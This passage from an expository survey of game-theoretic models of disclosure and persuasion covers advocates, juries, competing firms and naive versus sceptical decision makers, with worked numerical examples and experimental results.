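
Consulting many people may not solve the problem of unverifiable claims either. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) analyses a decision maker who hears from many people with the same preferences, each of whom has only a rough idea of the facts. It shows that even a large number of them cannot guarantee that the decision maker learns the truth. The result does not bear directly on adversarial debate, because these people aren't opposed advocates.

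Chen's example is a vote in which shareholders advise a manager on whether to buy another company. Everyone wants the purchase if it would be very profitable, and nobody does if it would be a disaster. In between, the shareholders oppose it, but the manager wants it because she enjoys running a larger firm. Suppose thousands of shareholders vote according to their own information. From the number of votes in favour, the manager can then infer almost exactly how profitable the purchase would be, and she goes ahead unless the count indicates a disaster. A shareholder's vote matters only if the count is right at her cutoff, which happens only when the purchase is a disaster or one of the intermediate cases. He opposes it in both, so he votes against it whatever his own information suggests. Every shareholder can reason this way, so they will not all vote according to their own information.

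Chen finds that as the number of voters grows, each vote comes to convey almost nothing, and even an unlimited number of votes does not fully reveal the state. When the manager and shareholders also differ moderately in how much risk of a bad purchase they will accept, even a tiny chance of the intermediate case stops a large electorate from communicating anything.

Part of the difficulty is that the manager interprets the vote correctly and acts on her own conclusions. If she could commit herself to following the majority, a large electorate would lead her to the right decision except in the intermediate case. A manager who followed the majority without thinking would get the same result, provided the shareholders knew that she would. When intermediate cases are rare, such a manager could do much better than one who acts on her own conclusions. Chen shows that a manager who can commit herself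 could get her preferred decision in every case by choosing at random between two majority rules.

### When lies are costly

Advocates can lie in most of their public claims, but a bigger lie tends to harm them more. In Vaccari's model, two opposed and perfectly informed advocates each report a number to a decision maker with two options, and an advocate loses more the further their report is from the truth.

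When claims cannot be checked, the advocates cannot both always be honest, because the decision maker would then believe them and an advocate could gain by lying. She also cannot ignore them altogether, because an ignored advocate saves money by telling the truth, which makes him worth listening to. Some equilibria lead her to the right decision every time, but they depend on odd beliefs. If she receives an unexpected pair of reports, she must conclude that an advocate deliberately acted against his own interests.

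Vaccari rules out such beliefs with two main requirements. A higher report must never make the option that suits higher numbers look worse, and the decision maker must not suspect an advocate of a lie that would leave him worse off even if it worked. Essentially one equilibrium remains, which Vaccari calls the adversarial equilibrium. Both advocates report the truth when it is far from the point where her best choice changes. When it is close to that point, each sometimes exaggerates, and does so unpredictably. An advocate wants either to exaggerate more than his opponent or to avoid the losses that lying brings, and his opponent could take advantage of him if he were predictable.

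The decision maker then has to judge which of two conflicting claims is strong enough to prevail, taking account of each advocate's bias and how easily he can lie. If the advocates are mirror images of each other, she follows whoever makes the more extreme claim, which is the same as averaging the claims and checking whether the result is above or below zero. A credulous decision maker who averages would then do just as well as a sceptic. The two differ when the advocates are unequal, because only the sceptic allows for one advocate being able to lie more easily.

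Sanesi and Vaccari use this equilibrium to ask when a rival helps. In their main numerical example, the benefit of the hospital committee's drug follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The manufacturer gains the benefit plus 1 if the committee adopts the drug, and he loses the square of the size of any lie he tells. The insurer's incentives mirror his.

How much the insurer helps depends on how the committee would treat the manufacturer's claims without the insurer. A naive committee ignores his unproven claims and is wrong half the time. A credulous one adopts any drug that he says is beneficial, so he lies whenever the true benefit is between about −0.62 and zero. A lenient sceptic requires a claimed benefit of at least 0.39, so he claims 0.39 for every drug whose true benefit is between −0.39 and 0.39. At −0.39, the lie costs him exactly what he gains from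 it. A strict sceptic requires a claimed benefit of at least 1. Claiming this for a drug with no benefit would gain the manufacturer 1 but also cost him 1, and for a harmful drug the lie would cost him more than he gained. The strict sceptic therefore adopts only beneficial drugs, although the makers of many of them have to exaggerate to get them adopted.

The table compares the error rates without the insurer and, in the adversarial equilibrium, with him.

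| Committee | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer and insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, ignores unproven claims | 50% | 50% |
| Credulous, averages conflicting claims | 23% | about 5.5% |
| Lenient sceptic | 15% | about 5.5% |
| Strict sceptic | 0% | about 5.5% |

The insurer helps the credulous committee most. He makes some of the manufacturer's lies fail, which gives the manufacturer a reason to tell the truth more often. But his own lies sometimes lead the committee to reject a beneficial drug, a mistake it did not make before. The strict sceptic gains nothing from him because it already made the right decision every time. Oddly, the naive committee does worst, because it ignores claims that are informative now that advocates have a strong reason not to lie.

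Sanesi and Vaccari prove more generally that a rival helps the decision maker if lying is costly enough for the rival. As the rival's lying costs rise, both sides tell the truth in more cases and the mistakes disappear, whereas a lenient committee that heard only the manufacturer would still make them. No single level of cost is enough for every committee, because a committee nearly as strict as the strict sceptic makes hardly any mistakes when it hears only the manufacturer. Their main argument for competition therefore depends on comparing it with the lenient sceptic. They justify this comparison with a condition on beliefs that selects the lenient outcome for a lone advocate and the adversarial equilibrium for two. A reader who doubts that condition has less reason to accept the comparison.

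### An experiment with one and two advocates

Albertazzi and colleagues tested a similar game online in 2021 with 192 students recruited through the University of Trento. Each played 30 rounds in groups of three that changed every round. The computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it to two advocates. A decision maker guessed whether it was positive or negative, and earned 600 points if she was right and 200 if wrong. One advocate always wanted her to guess positive and the other negative. Each received 1,200 points if she made the guess he wanted and 400 if she did not, minus about 8.3 points for each unit by which his report differed from the true number. In half of the sessions, only the first advocate could report.

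Decision makers guessed correctly 72.2 percent of the time with one advocate and 74.0 percent with two. Competition had no statistically significant effect on their earnings. But the advocates' lies cost an average of 181.6 points per group with two advocates, compared with 85.9 with one. Each advocate spent about as much on lying as a lone advocate did, but lying worked less often. Advocates earned less when they competed, and so did the group as a whole.

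Adding a rival advocate changed which mistakes decision makers made more than how many they made. With one advocate, they were right 81 percent of the time when the number was positive, as the advocate wanted them to believe, and 64 percent of the time when it was negative. With two, the figures were 75 and 73 percent. Decision makers were right 95 percent of the time when both advocates reported the same sign, but 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance, when the advocates contradicted each other.

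A comparison with theory partly explains this result. In the equilibrium where a lone advocate reveals least, decision makers would be right only 53 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in the adversarial equilibrium. Participants did better than both predictions because the advocates lied less than predicted. This was especially true of the lone advocate, who misreported the sign of an unfavourable number 39 percent of the time rather than the predicted 95 percent, so a rival had less to correct.

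Better reasoning by the decision makers might not have helped much. The published figures imply that the average of the two reports had the correct sign in about 71 percent of rounds, so always following it would have worked nearly as well as the participants' own guesses. In the theoretical equilibria where decision makers are always right, they ignore modest claims. With one advocate, for example, they guess positive only if he reports at least 96, but the advocates in the experiment hardly ever reported numbers that high.

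This was a single experiment with students, fixed lying costs and advocates who had the same information, so it gives little evidence about disputes in which each side can uncover different facts. Albertazzi and colleagues review earlier experiments, which also had mixed results. Some found that people made no better use of two experts who were free to say anything than of one, while others came close to full revelation. In a market experiment by Agranov and colleagues, competition made sellers lie more often and buyers more credulous, a combination that the averaging example does not allow for.

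### Believing a claim unless someone refutes it

Lies can also fail because an opponent exposes them. Lipman and Seppi study partial provability, where advocates can prove some things but not everything. One simple rule for a decision maker facing such advocates is to believe a claim unless somebody refutes it.

The earlier example with five qualities shows how little proof this can require. The seller named a quality, and the critic could prove only that a false claim was false. If there were 1,000 possible qualities, proving the true one would require ruling out the other 999, but the critic would still have to rule out only the one the seller claimed. Similarly, if a defendant says he was in Leeds at noon, the prosecutor can refute him without proving where he was.

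This rule suits a credulous buyer well, since she already believes claims until someone disproves them, but she must also respond correctly when the critic refutes a claim. Suppose she crosses out the false quality and averages the other four. A seller with a quality of 1 or 2 can then claim a 3. If the critic refutes this, the buyer averages 1, 2, 4 and 5, and still pays 3. She overpays by 0.6 on average, as much as a naive buyer does when there is no critic.

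To prevent this, she must respond to a refuted seller by valuing his product at 1, as in the earlier example, or by accepting whatever the critic then says about it. She does not need to work out anyone's strategy, so a simple instruction could teach her to do this. But this response is safe only if the seller knows the truth, because a seller who honestly mistakes a 4 for a 5 would receive 1.

The rule also requires an opponent who wants to refute each harmful lie. Two sellers whose products share a harmful ingredient can both call it safe, and neither will contradict the other. The opponent must also be able to refute the lie. Suppose the critic can disprove every false claim except that a product is a 4. Sellers whose product is a 1, 2 or 3 then all claim it is a 4, and the credulous buyer who believes them overpays by 1.2 on average.

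A sceptical buyer who knows about this gap does not overpay on average. If the seller claims a 4, she values the product at 7/3, or about 2.33. A seller with a 3 does better to tell the truth, so only sellers with a 1, 2 or 4 make the claim, and 7/3 is the average of their qualities. But a lie that the critic cannot refute still harms her, because she cannot tell these three products apart, and it harms the honest seller with a 4, who receives far less than the product is worth.

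## Advocates who can prove facts only about their own side

In many disputes, each advocate has evidence about his own product or conduct and none about his opponent's. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem does not cover such disputes, because it assumes that a single advocate can prove all the relevant facts. Without that assumption, advocates can mislead a naive buyer even if all the theorem's other assumptions hold.

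Suppose two sellers offer products at the same price, and a buyer will buy exactly one of them. Each product has a quality from 1 to 5, with every level equally likely. Both sellers know both qualities, and each wants the buyer to choose his product. Proof is free, but each seller can prove only the quality of his own product.

A naive buyer values a product of undisclosed quality at 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 prove it and sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent. If one product is a 2 and the other is a 1, she hears nothing, thinks both are worth 3 and picks the worse one half the time. The seller of the 2 would like to correct her, but he can prove only that his own product is below average, which would lose him the sale. She makes the same mistake when a 3 competes with a 1 or a 2. Overall, she picks the worse product in 12 percent of cases.

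If each seller could prove the other's quality, the seller of the better product would prove that the other was worse, and the naive buyer would always choose correctly. A sceptical buyer chooses correctly even when sellers can prove only their own quality. She takes silence as a sign of a 1, so a seller with a 2 proves it and wins the sale. The whole loss in this example therefore comes from the buyer's naivety.

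### Two drug companies

Divided evidence can also hurt people who reason perfectly. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two companies that each sell a drug with a 20 percent chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work well for them. The other half buy that drug only if they think its chance of working well is above 50 percent.

Each company can either reveal nothing or let every patient find out whether its drug will work well for them. It has to choose before it knows the results, and it cannot test the other company's drug. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from each company, with company 1's share first.

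| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both companies stay silent, the undemanding patients split evenly between them and the demanding ones buy nothing. If only company 1 reveals, it wins the 20 percent of patients for whom its drug works well. The other 80 percent learn that the drug will not work well for them, and the undemanding half of this group buys from company 2. If both reveal, the undemanding patients again split evenly, but 36 percent of the demanding patients now find at least one drug that works well for them, which adds 9 percentage points to each company's share.

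Company 1 sells more by staying silent, whether company 2 stays silent (0.25 instead of 0.20) or reveals (0.40 instead of 0.34). The same is true of company 2, so neither reveals anything, although both would sell more if both revealed. If the companies colluded to maximise their total sales, they would reveal everything. Competition also hurts the patients. Only 20 percent of the undemanding ones get a drug that works well, instead of 36 percent, and the demanding ones get no drug.

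These patients update their beliefs correctly on everything they learn, but they can infer nothing from a company's silence because the company chose to stay silent before knowing any results. Naive patients would do exactly as well, so greater scepticism would not help.

But if each company already knew which patients its drug would help, it would gain by proving this to them. Even naive patients would then choose as well as if they knew everything.

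The problem also disappears if each company can report on the other's drug. Reporting how well company 2's drug works raises company 1's share from 0.25 to 0.40 if neither company has revealed anything, and from 0.20 to 0.34 if company 2 has already reported on company 1's drug. Each company therefore reports on the other's drug, and the patients learn everything.

### What one advocate can add alone

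Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from this contrast. They call a situation "Blackwell-connected" if, whatever the other advocates reveal, each advocate can add enough evidence on his own to reach any more informative result that all of them could have produced together. The name refers to the statistician David Blackwell, who defined what it means for one body of evidence to be more informative than another.

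Their theorem compares competing advocates with advocates who collude to maximise their combined payoff. Collusion can never reveal more than competition, whatever the advocates want, if and only if the situation is Blackwell-connected. (The theorem leaves out equilibria in which advocates choose at random.)

The proof resembles the one for Milgrom and Roberts's theorem. Suppose colluding advocates would reveal more than competing ones do in some equilibrium. Collusion gives them a higher combined payoff, so at least one advocate prefers the collusive outcome. If the situation is Blackwell-connected, he can produce that outcome himself by adding evidence, so the competing advocates were not in equilibrium. If the situation is not Blackwell-connected, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that there are some preferences for which collusion would reveal more.

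Competition may not reveal the truth even when the theorem's condition holds. Two sellers whose products share a harmful ingredient may meet the condition, because either can prove the harm, yet they hide it whether they compete or collude. Competition and collusion may also reveal different facts, in which case neither is more informative.

The condition is quite demanding. Suppose each advocate can run as many identical trials as he likes, but if he runs any, he must run at least two. Either could produce any feasible amount of evidence alone, including three trials. But if one has run two, the other cannot raise the total to three, so the condition fails. It holds if every advocate can run any experiment, including one whose results depend on his rivals' results. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find that in this case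 adding advocates, or making their interests more opposed, never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative.

Whether advocates can prove facts about both sides or only their own matters for competition policy. Suppose two drug companies want to form a joint venture to coordinate their clinical trials. If each can already commission trials that cover both drugs, the venture cannot leave patients better informed. If each can study only its own drug, the venture might inform patients better, depending on how they choose between the drugs.

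Limited research capacity can have the same effect as divided evidence. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and a competitor does not. Doubts about the ingredients' safety hurt the first company a lot and help its competitor a little. If either company could settle the question alone, the first would do so. But if each can do only a limited amount of research, the first does all it can and the competitor does none. Unlike the sellers in earlier examples, who paid someone to keep quiet, the first company would pay its competitor to do research too, but they may be unable to write a contract for it.

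Advocates can even fail to reveal facts that they all want known. Suppose two partners in a building project each hold one of two engineering reports. Together the reports are reassuring, but either one alone is alarming. Both partners want the public to see both reports, but would rather it saw neither than just one. If each expects the other to stay silent, neither publishes. A partner who held both reports would publish them.

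### Naive buyers among sceptical ones

Naivety matters more when firms know their products' quality and also set prices. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, analyse two firms whose products each have quality 1 with probability θ (theta) and are otherwise worthless. Both firms know both qualities, but each can prove only its own. They choose their prices at the same time as they decide what to disclose, and production costs nothing. A share χ of buyers is naive and the rest are sceptical. (In Eyster and Rabin's formula, χ measured how strongly one person was cursed. Here it is the proportion of people who are fully cursed.)

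A firm proves its quality if that quality is 1 and stays silent if it is 0. If both products have the same quality, competition drives both prices to zero and nobody is exploited. If they differ, sceptical buyers know that the silent firm's product is worthless, but naive buyers still value it at θ, the average quality.

The good firm can then compete for all buyers or sell only to the sceptical ones. To be sure of winning the naive buyers, it has to offer them a gain of at least θ, which is what they think they would get from the silent firm's product if it were free. It must therefore charge no more than 1 − θ, and it earns 1 − θ by selling to everyone at that price. If it charges 1 instead, it sells only to the sceptical buyers and earns 1 − χ. Competing for everyone is at least as profitable if χ is at least θ, in which case the good firm charges 1 − θ and all buyers choose the good product.

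If χ is smaller than θ, the firms vary their prices unpredictably. The good firm charges between 1 − χ and 1, and the bad firm between θ − χ and θ. With θ = 0.6 and χ = 0.2, the good firm's product costs between 0.8 and 1, and the bad firm's worthless product between 0.4 and 0.6. In this example, the good firm charges its maximum price two thirds of the time. Sceptical buyers always choose the good product, but naive buyers choose whichever product looks like the better bargain.

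Ispano and Schwardmann's formulas give the following averages for θ = 0.6 when the two products differ in quality. A buyer's gain is the true quality minus the price.

| Share of buyers who are naive | Average price of good product | Naive buyers who choose the worthless product | Naive buyer's gain | Sceptical buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.37 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 60% | −0.07 | 0.18 |
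| 60% or more | 0.40 | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A naive buyer is worse off when fewer other buyers are naive, because the good firm has less reason to compete for her. To win a small group of naive buyers, it would have to charge all the sceptical ones less too. When naive buyers are numerous, the firm cuts its price to win them, which helps all buyers. With a single seller the effect was the opposite, and sceptical buyers protected naive ones.

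Milgrom and Roberts's naive decision maker avoids this problem because the advocates can each prove everything, do not set prices, and have no sceptical buyers to target instead. Even in Ispano and Schwardmann's model, buyers choose correctly if they are all naive or all sceptical.

Consumer education can therefore backfire. Suppose a campaign reduces the share of naive buyers from 60 percent to 40. Before it, everyone bought the good product for 0.40. Afterwards, 60 percent of those who are still naive buy the worthless product. Even the people who learned to be sceptical are worse off, because they now pay 0.82 on average. A label that only some shoppers read can have the same effect. If a policy informs everyone, all buyers choose the good product, but its maker can then charge 1, so they gain nothing. This helps naive buyers if 20 percent of the market was naive, but hurts every buyer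 if 60 percent was.

A warning that makes every naive buyer somewhat more suspicious may work better than a campaign that fully educates only some of them. If naive buyers are 20 percent of the market and a warning lowers their valuation of the silent firm's product from 0.6 to 0.2, the good firm will charge 0.80 and sell to every buyer, and naive and sceptical buyers will each gain 0.20. Some buyers may become suspicious without a warning when one firm shows proof and the other does not. Ispano and Schwardmann argue that their conclusions still hold if this suspicion is only partial, although the deception ends sooner.

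Ispano and Schwardmann (2023), the version published in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, reports the same main result, that firms exploit naive buyers when the two products differ in quality, few buyers are naive and average quality is high.

Additional firms make the problem rarer. As Ispano and Schwardmann observed in their 2016 draft, two firms with good products are enough to drive the price to zero and win every buyer. With θ = 0.6, the chance that exactly one firm has a good product is 48 percent with two firms but only about 8 percent with five. When exactly one firm has a good product and χ is below θ, every naive buyer chooses a worthless product but pays nothing for it, because the bad firms also compete with one another.

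### More rivals, less disclosure

Adding more firms can also make each firm less willing to disclose. *Competition, Comparative Performance, and Market Transparency* (Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone, 2012) studies firms that may or may not have news about their own value, as in Dye's model. Investors value each firm on what they know and also award a prize to the one that discloses the best news. *Essays in Finance* (Davies, 2013), which includes the same paper, compares this prize to the money that flows into a top-ranked investment fund.

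A firm with mediocre news can stay silent and look like a firm with no news, or it can disclose and compete for the prize. A firm with the worst news that anyone would disclose wins only if all its rivals are silent. With N firms, if each rival is silent with probability s, this happens with probability s^(N − 1), which shrinks quickly as N grows, so additional rivals make disclosure less attractive.

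Suppose a firm's news is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, each firm has news half the time, and the prize is worth 0.5. The next table shows how often a firm that has news discloses it. Carlin and colleagues assume sceptical investors, but the same calculation works for naive ones, who value every silent firm at 0.

| Number of firms | Sceptical investors | Naive investors |
|---|---|---|
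| 2 | 74% | 67% |
| 5 | 64% | 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 59% | 50% |

The bottom row also shows how often firms would disclose without a prize, so additional rivals reduce only the extra disclosure that the prize created. Naivety lowers disclosure in every row because a firm loses less by staying silent when investors do not hold silence against it.

The result holds under several changes to the model, such as smaller prizes for runners-up or firms that disclose in turn. A prize that grows with the number of firms can overturn it, but with the numbers above, the prize would have to grow by about 41 percent for every firm added. The pattern also changes if additional firms reduce each firm's sales, because the prize then matters more relative to the firm's other income. In a small industry, disclosure may first rise with the number of firms and then fall.

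The harm from undisclosed information depends on what the investor needs to know. Firms in this model never hide above-average news. With two firms, the chance that at least one discloses such news is 44 percent, and with ten it is 94 percent. A naive investor who only wants to find one good firm is better off with more firms. The missing information hurts someone who has to value a particular firm, such as an investor who already owns shares in it.

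Au and Kawai's single-period model, in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), reaches the opposite conclusion, although its advocates also reveal information only about their own proposals. With infinitely many advocates, the decision maker learns everything. The results probably differ because of what losers receive. A silent firm in Carlin and colleagues' model keeps its market value, while an advocate whose proposal loses in Au and Kawai's model keeps nothing comparable. More rivals should therefore increase disclosure when the decision maker picks one winner, and may reduce it when losers still profit from their reputations.

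### Whether rivals can expose each other

Divided evidence matters less when rivals can document each other's faults, as they often can. For example, a carmaker can buy a competitor's car and take it apart. Firms often have a motive to expose these faults too. In Ispano and Schwardmann's model with 20 percent naive buyers, the good firm earns 0.80, but it could earn 1 by proving to everyone that its competitor's product is worthless. Every buyer would then choose correctly, as Milgrom and Roberts's theorem predicts. But they would all pay the full value of the good firm's product, so naive buyers would be better off by 0.37 and sceptical ones worse off by 0.04.

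Advocates may be unable to prove facts about a rival because they lack access to its records. Taking a car apart does not reveal what its maker's internal safety tests found, and a hospital's competitors cannot read its patients' files. Contracts can also restrict tests that outsiders could otherwise use. Some database companies' licences, for example, forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. Litigants have better access to each other's records through pretrial discovery, so the assumption that one advocate can prove everything is more realistic in a lawsuit than in most markets.

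The law also restricts attacks on competitors. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention that a drug company may not be allowed to run trials of a competitor's drug. European Union law permits comparative advertising only if it objectively compares relevant and verifiable features and does not denigrate the competitor. In the United States, a company can sue a competitor over a false or misleading comparison. These rules deter false attacks, but they also make true ones more expensive, so a firm may not publicize a competitor's faults if doing so would win it only a few customers.

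Even a legal and accurate attack may not persuade anyone. A company that tests a competitor's product can choose conditions that favor its own, and buyers may not be able to check how it ran the test. This makes its report closer to cheap talk than to hard evidence, and a naive buyer ignores it. An independent laboratory can solve this problem if buyers know and trust it.

A naive buyer can do worse when only one seller can prove the quality of the other's product than when neither can. In the earlier example of two sellers whose products are a 2 and a 1, suppose only the seller of the 1 can prove the other's quality. He truthfully shows that the other product is a 2 and says nothing about his own. The naive buyer still values his at 3, so she picks the worse product every time instead of half the time. A sceptical buyer would wonder why he had not proved his own product's quality. A large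 company that can afford to test a small competitor's product, but whose own records are closed, may be in the same position as the seller of the 1.

Some firms also have little to gain from attacking a rival. In Carlin and colleagues' model, a silent firm already cannot win the prize, so exposing its bad news does not help any other firm win. When there are many competitors, a firm that pays to expose one of them shares the customers who leave that competitor with all the others.

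Salad dressing shows that access to facts about a rival's product may not be enough to get them to shoppers. According to Ispano and Schwardmann, Alan Mathios found in 2000 that producers left the fat content off the labels of fattier dressings, although they knew it and could have printed it for almost nothing. Any competitor could have bought a bottle and had it analysed. But a low-fat brand would have had to get the results to shoppers before they chose a bottle, and its advertisement would also have helped every other low-fat brand.

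## More evidence than the decision maker sees

A bottle of salad dressing has a single fat content, which fits easily on a label, but most disputes depend on many facts. The two sides in a lawsuit may together hold thousands of documents, and a judge or juror will read only some of them.

Suppose twelve equally important items of evidence bear on a decision. Each favours either the plaintiff or the defendant, and the side with more items ought to win. Both advocates know all the items and can show any of them, unlike the sellers, who could prove only the quality of their own products. Showing an item takes no money or effort, and the decision maker will look at as many as she is given. Each advocate then shows every item that favours him. If nine favour the plaintiff and three favour the defendant, the decision maker sees all twelve. She doesn't need to infer anything from an advocate's silence,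 so it doesn't matter whether she is naive.

All of these conditions are needed. A thirteenth item that hurt both sides would stay hidden, as the sellers' shared ingredient did. If the plaintiff had found only four of his nine items, the decision maker would see four against three. Limits and costs create a different problem, because they make an advocate choose among items he wants to show.

### Three items a side

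Suppose a case has twelve items of evidence and the court lets each side show only three. If nine items favour the plaintiff and three favour the defendant, the decision maker sees three items for each side. The same happens if the items split evenly or if nine favour the defendant. Even a sceptical decision maker cannot tell these cases apart by counting. If each item were equally likely to favour either side, 96 percent of cases would look like this.

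Very one-sided cases do look different to the decision maker. When ten items favour the plaintiff and two favour the defendant, she sees three against two. A sceptical decision maker infers that the defendant had no third item to show, so the seven items she has not seen must all favour the plaintiff. A naive one expects those seven to divide evenly and estimates that the evidence favours the plaintiff by 6.5 items to 5.5. She still favours the right side, so her mistake is harmless if she only has to name a winner. But if she has to award damages in proportion to the evidence, the plaintiff gets 54 percent of his claim instead of 83 percent.

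A tiny random sample can be more useful than a larger one picked by the advocates. When each advocate presents three items, either decision maker can only guess, and she would choose the weaker side in about 37 percent of all cases. If a clerk drew one item at random and she ruled for the side it favoured, she would choose the weaker side in only about 27 percent.

A limit of six items a side would let both decision makers pick the right winner, because a split of seven to five would look like six to five. The naive one would still underestimate how one-sided the evidence was.

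The decision maker's own attention can also be a limit. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, model jurors who find evidence tiring to process. A judge can make the verdict more accurate by excluding some relevant evidence, because the jurors then concentrate on more informative items. It matters who decides what to leave out, because the judge in this model wants an accurate verdict, while an advocate with three slots to fill wants to win.

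### A proof in two parts

A limit is more harmful when items prove something only in combination. Suppose a manufacturer is liable only if it knew about a defect and kept selling the product. An internal email would prove that it knew, and an invoice would prove a later sale. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the other, so the manufacturer is liable in a quarter of cases. Each side may show only one document.

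If the plaintiff shows the email, a naive decision maker still thinks a later sale is as likely as not, so she puts the chance of liability at one half. A sceptic realises that a plaintiff who had only the email would have shown it too. If a plaintiff with both documents picks one at random, the correct probability of liability is one third. The sceptic therefore rules for the manufacturer and is wrong in 25 percent of all cases. If the naive decision maker tosses a coin to decide, she is wrong in 37.5 percent of all cases. Both would decide correctly if they could see a second document.

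The sceptic does much better, deciding every case correctly, if the manufacturer can disprove either fact with a single document of its own. The manufacturer will do so whenever it can, so if it shows nothing, she infers that both facts are true. The naive decision maker does not make this inference and is still wrong in 12.5 percent of cases. A rule that holds the manufacturer liable unless it disproves one of the two facts would remove her remaining mistakes, much as a burden of proof did when one advocate was better informed.

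### Rules for a short debate

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask how a listener should judge a debate too short to bring out all the evidence. In their model, five aspects of a question each favour one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three aspects on his side ought to win. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the listener does not and can hear only two arguments in total. A debater can argue only from aspects that favour him. A rule fixed in advance determines who wins, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations lead to the wrong result.

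If each debater makes one argument, a naive listener sees a tie and might as well toss a coin. On average, she would be wrong in 15 of the 32 combinations. The next table shows how much better a fixed rule can do.

| Who speaks | Rule for winning | Wrong results out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater, two arguments | Any two arguments win | 10 |
| One debater, two arguments | The two aspects must be neighbours in the list | 5 |
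| One debater, two arguments | Best possible rule | 4 |
| Both at once, one argument each | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One after the other, one argument each | Best possible rule | 3 |

The best rule for a single speaker puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requires him to present two aspects from the same group. Anyone with three aspects on his side must have two in the same group, so a speaker who deserves to win always can. The rule fails only when he has exactly two aspects on his side and both are in the same group.

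When the debaters take turns, the best rule specifies which answers defeat each argument. If the first debater argues from aspect 1, the second wins only by answering with aspect 2. Aspect 2 loses to 3 or 5, aspect 3 only to 4, aspect 4 to 2 or 5, and aspect 5 to 1 or 4. A first debater who has only aspects 1 and 2 can argue from 1 and wrongly win, because his opponent cannot answer with 2. The same happens if he has only 3 and 4 and argues from 3. If he has 1, 3 and 5, he wrongly loses, because his opponent can defeat any argument he makes.

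Under this rule, the strength of an argument depends on what it answers, even though all five aspects are equally important. Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other, so whichever is raised first wins. The rule makes the second debater's choice informative, though this result would seem absurd to a listener who gave equal arguments equal weight. If the second debater answers aspect 1 with anything except aspect 2, he in effect admits that aspect 2 is against him.

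Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge debates somewhat like this. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, which is near Bangkok, though location had nothing to do with the question. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78 percent of another group chose Brussels. These were small, informal surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the idea needs more experiments.

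A naive listener can follow a rule of this kind, but simple versions may lose much of the benefit. If the second debater had to answer an East Asian city with another East Asian city, and any other city with one from outside the region, the listener would be wrong in seven combinations. With the same two groups, she would make only four mistakes if she heard a single speaker and required two cities from one group. Even a listener who draws correct inferences may end up with a poor convention. In one natural equilibrium, each debater uses the next favourable aspect in the list, and the listener makes seven mistakes.

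The decision maker can avoid all mistakes if debaters may make claims as well as present evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a rule under which the first debater names three aspects and wins unless his opponent shows that one of them is against him. In the twelve-item case, the plaintiff would name seven items. If seven items do favour him, the defendant cannot refute him, and if only six or fewer do, at least one of the items he names must favour the defendant. The decision maker therefore reaches the right verdict after seeing at most one item. This is a version of the earlier rule of believing a claim until someone refutes it, and it has the same limits.

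### Juries that mistake selected evidence for a random sample

Even when a court sets no limit on evidence, it may see only part of it because evidence is expensive to find. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) studies a jury that does not realise the litigants have selected what they present. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) explains the model using a biased coin. Both litigants know the defendant's true share of the liability, p, but the jury does not. Each toss of the coin favours the plaintiff with probability p and the defendant otherwise. The litigants pay a constant amount per toss and report only the results that help them, but the jury treats these as a random sample. In numerical examples, Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury still estimates p correctly.

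A simplified version shows why. Suppose the plaintiff reports H favourable results and the defendant reports T, and the jury awards the plaintiff a fraction H ÷ (H + T) of a disputed sum S. The plaintiff pays c₁ per toss and needs 1/p tosses on average to get a favourable result, so each one costs him c₁/p. Each costs the defendant c₂/(1 − p). Both continue until one more favourable result would be worth no more than it costs, which gives

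S × T ÷ (H + T)² = c₁ ÷ p for the plaintiff, and

S × H ÷ (H + T)² = c₂ ÷ (1 − p) for the defendant.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

H ÷ T = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (c₂ ÷ c₁).

If a toss costs both sides the same, H ÷ T equals p ÷ (1 − p), so the fraction of results that favour the plaintiff is p.

Suppose the litigants are fighting over $64,000, the plaintiff's true share is 0.75, and each toss is a consultation with an expert who charges $1,000. The plaintiff stops when he has nine favourable reports and the defendant when he has three. Each has then consulted twelve experts on average, and the plaintiff hides about three unfavourable reports and the defendant about nine. The jury sees nine reports for the plaintiff and three for the defendant, the same proportions as in a complete set of twelve, so it awards the correct 75 percent even if it doesn't suspect that reports are hidden.

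This depends on both sides paying the same price for evidence. If each expert costs the plaintiff $3,000 and the defendant $1,000, both spend $16,000. The plaintiff consults between five and six experts on average and gets four favourable reports. The defendant consults sixteen and also gets four. The jury sees four reports from each side and awards 50 percent, although the plaintiff's case is as strong as before.

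A tight budget has a similar effect. If each expert costs either side $1,000 but the plaintiff has only $4,000, he can expect to find three favourable reports. The defendant's best response is four reports, and the award falls to 43 percent.

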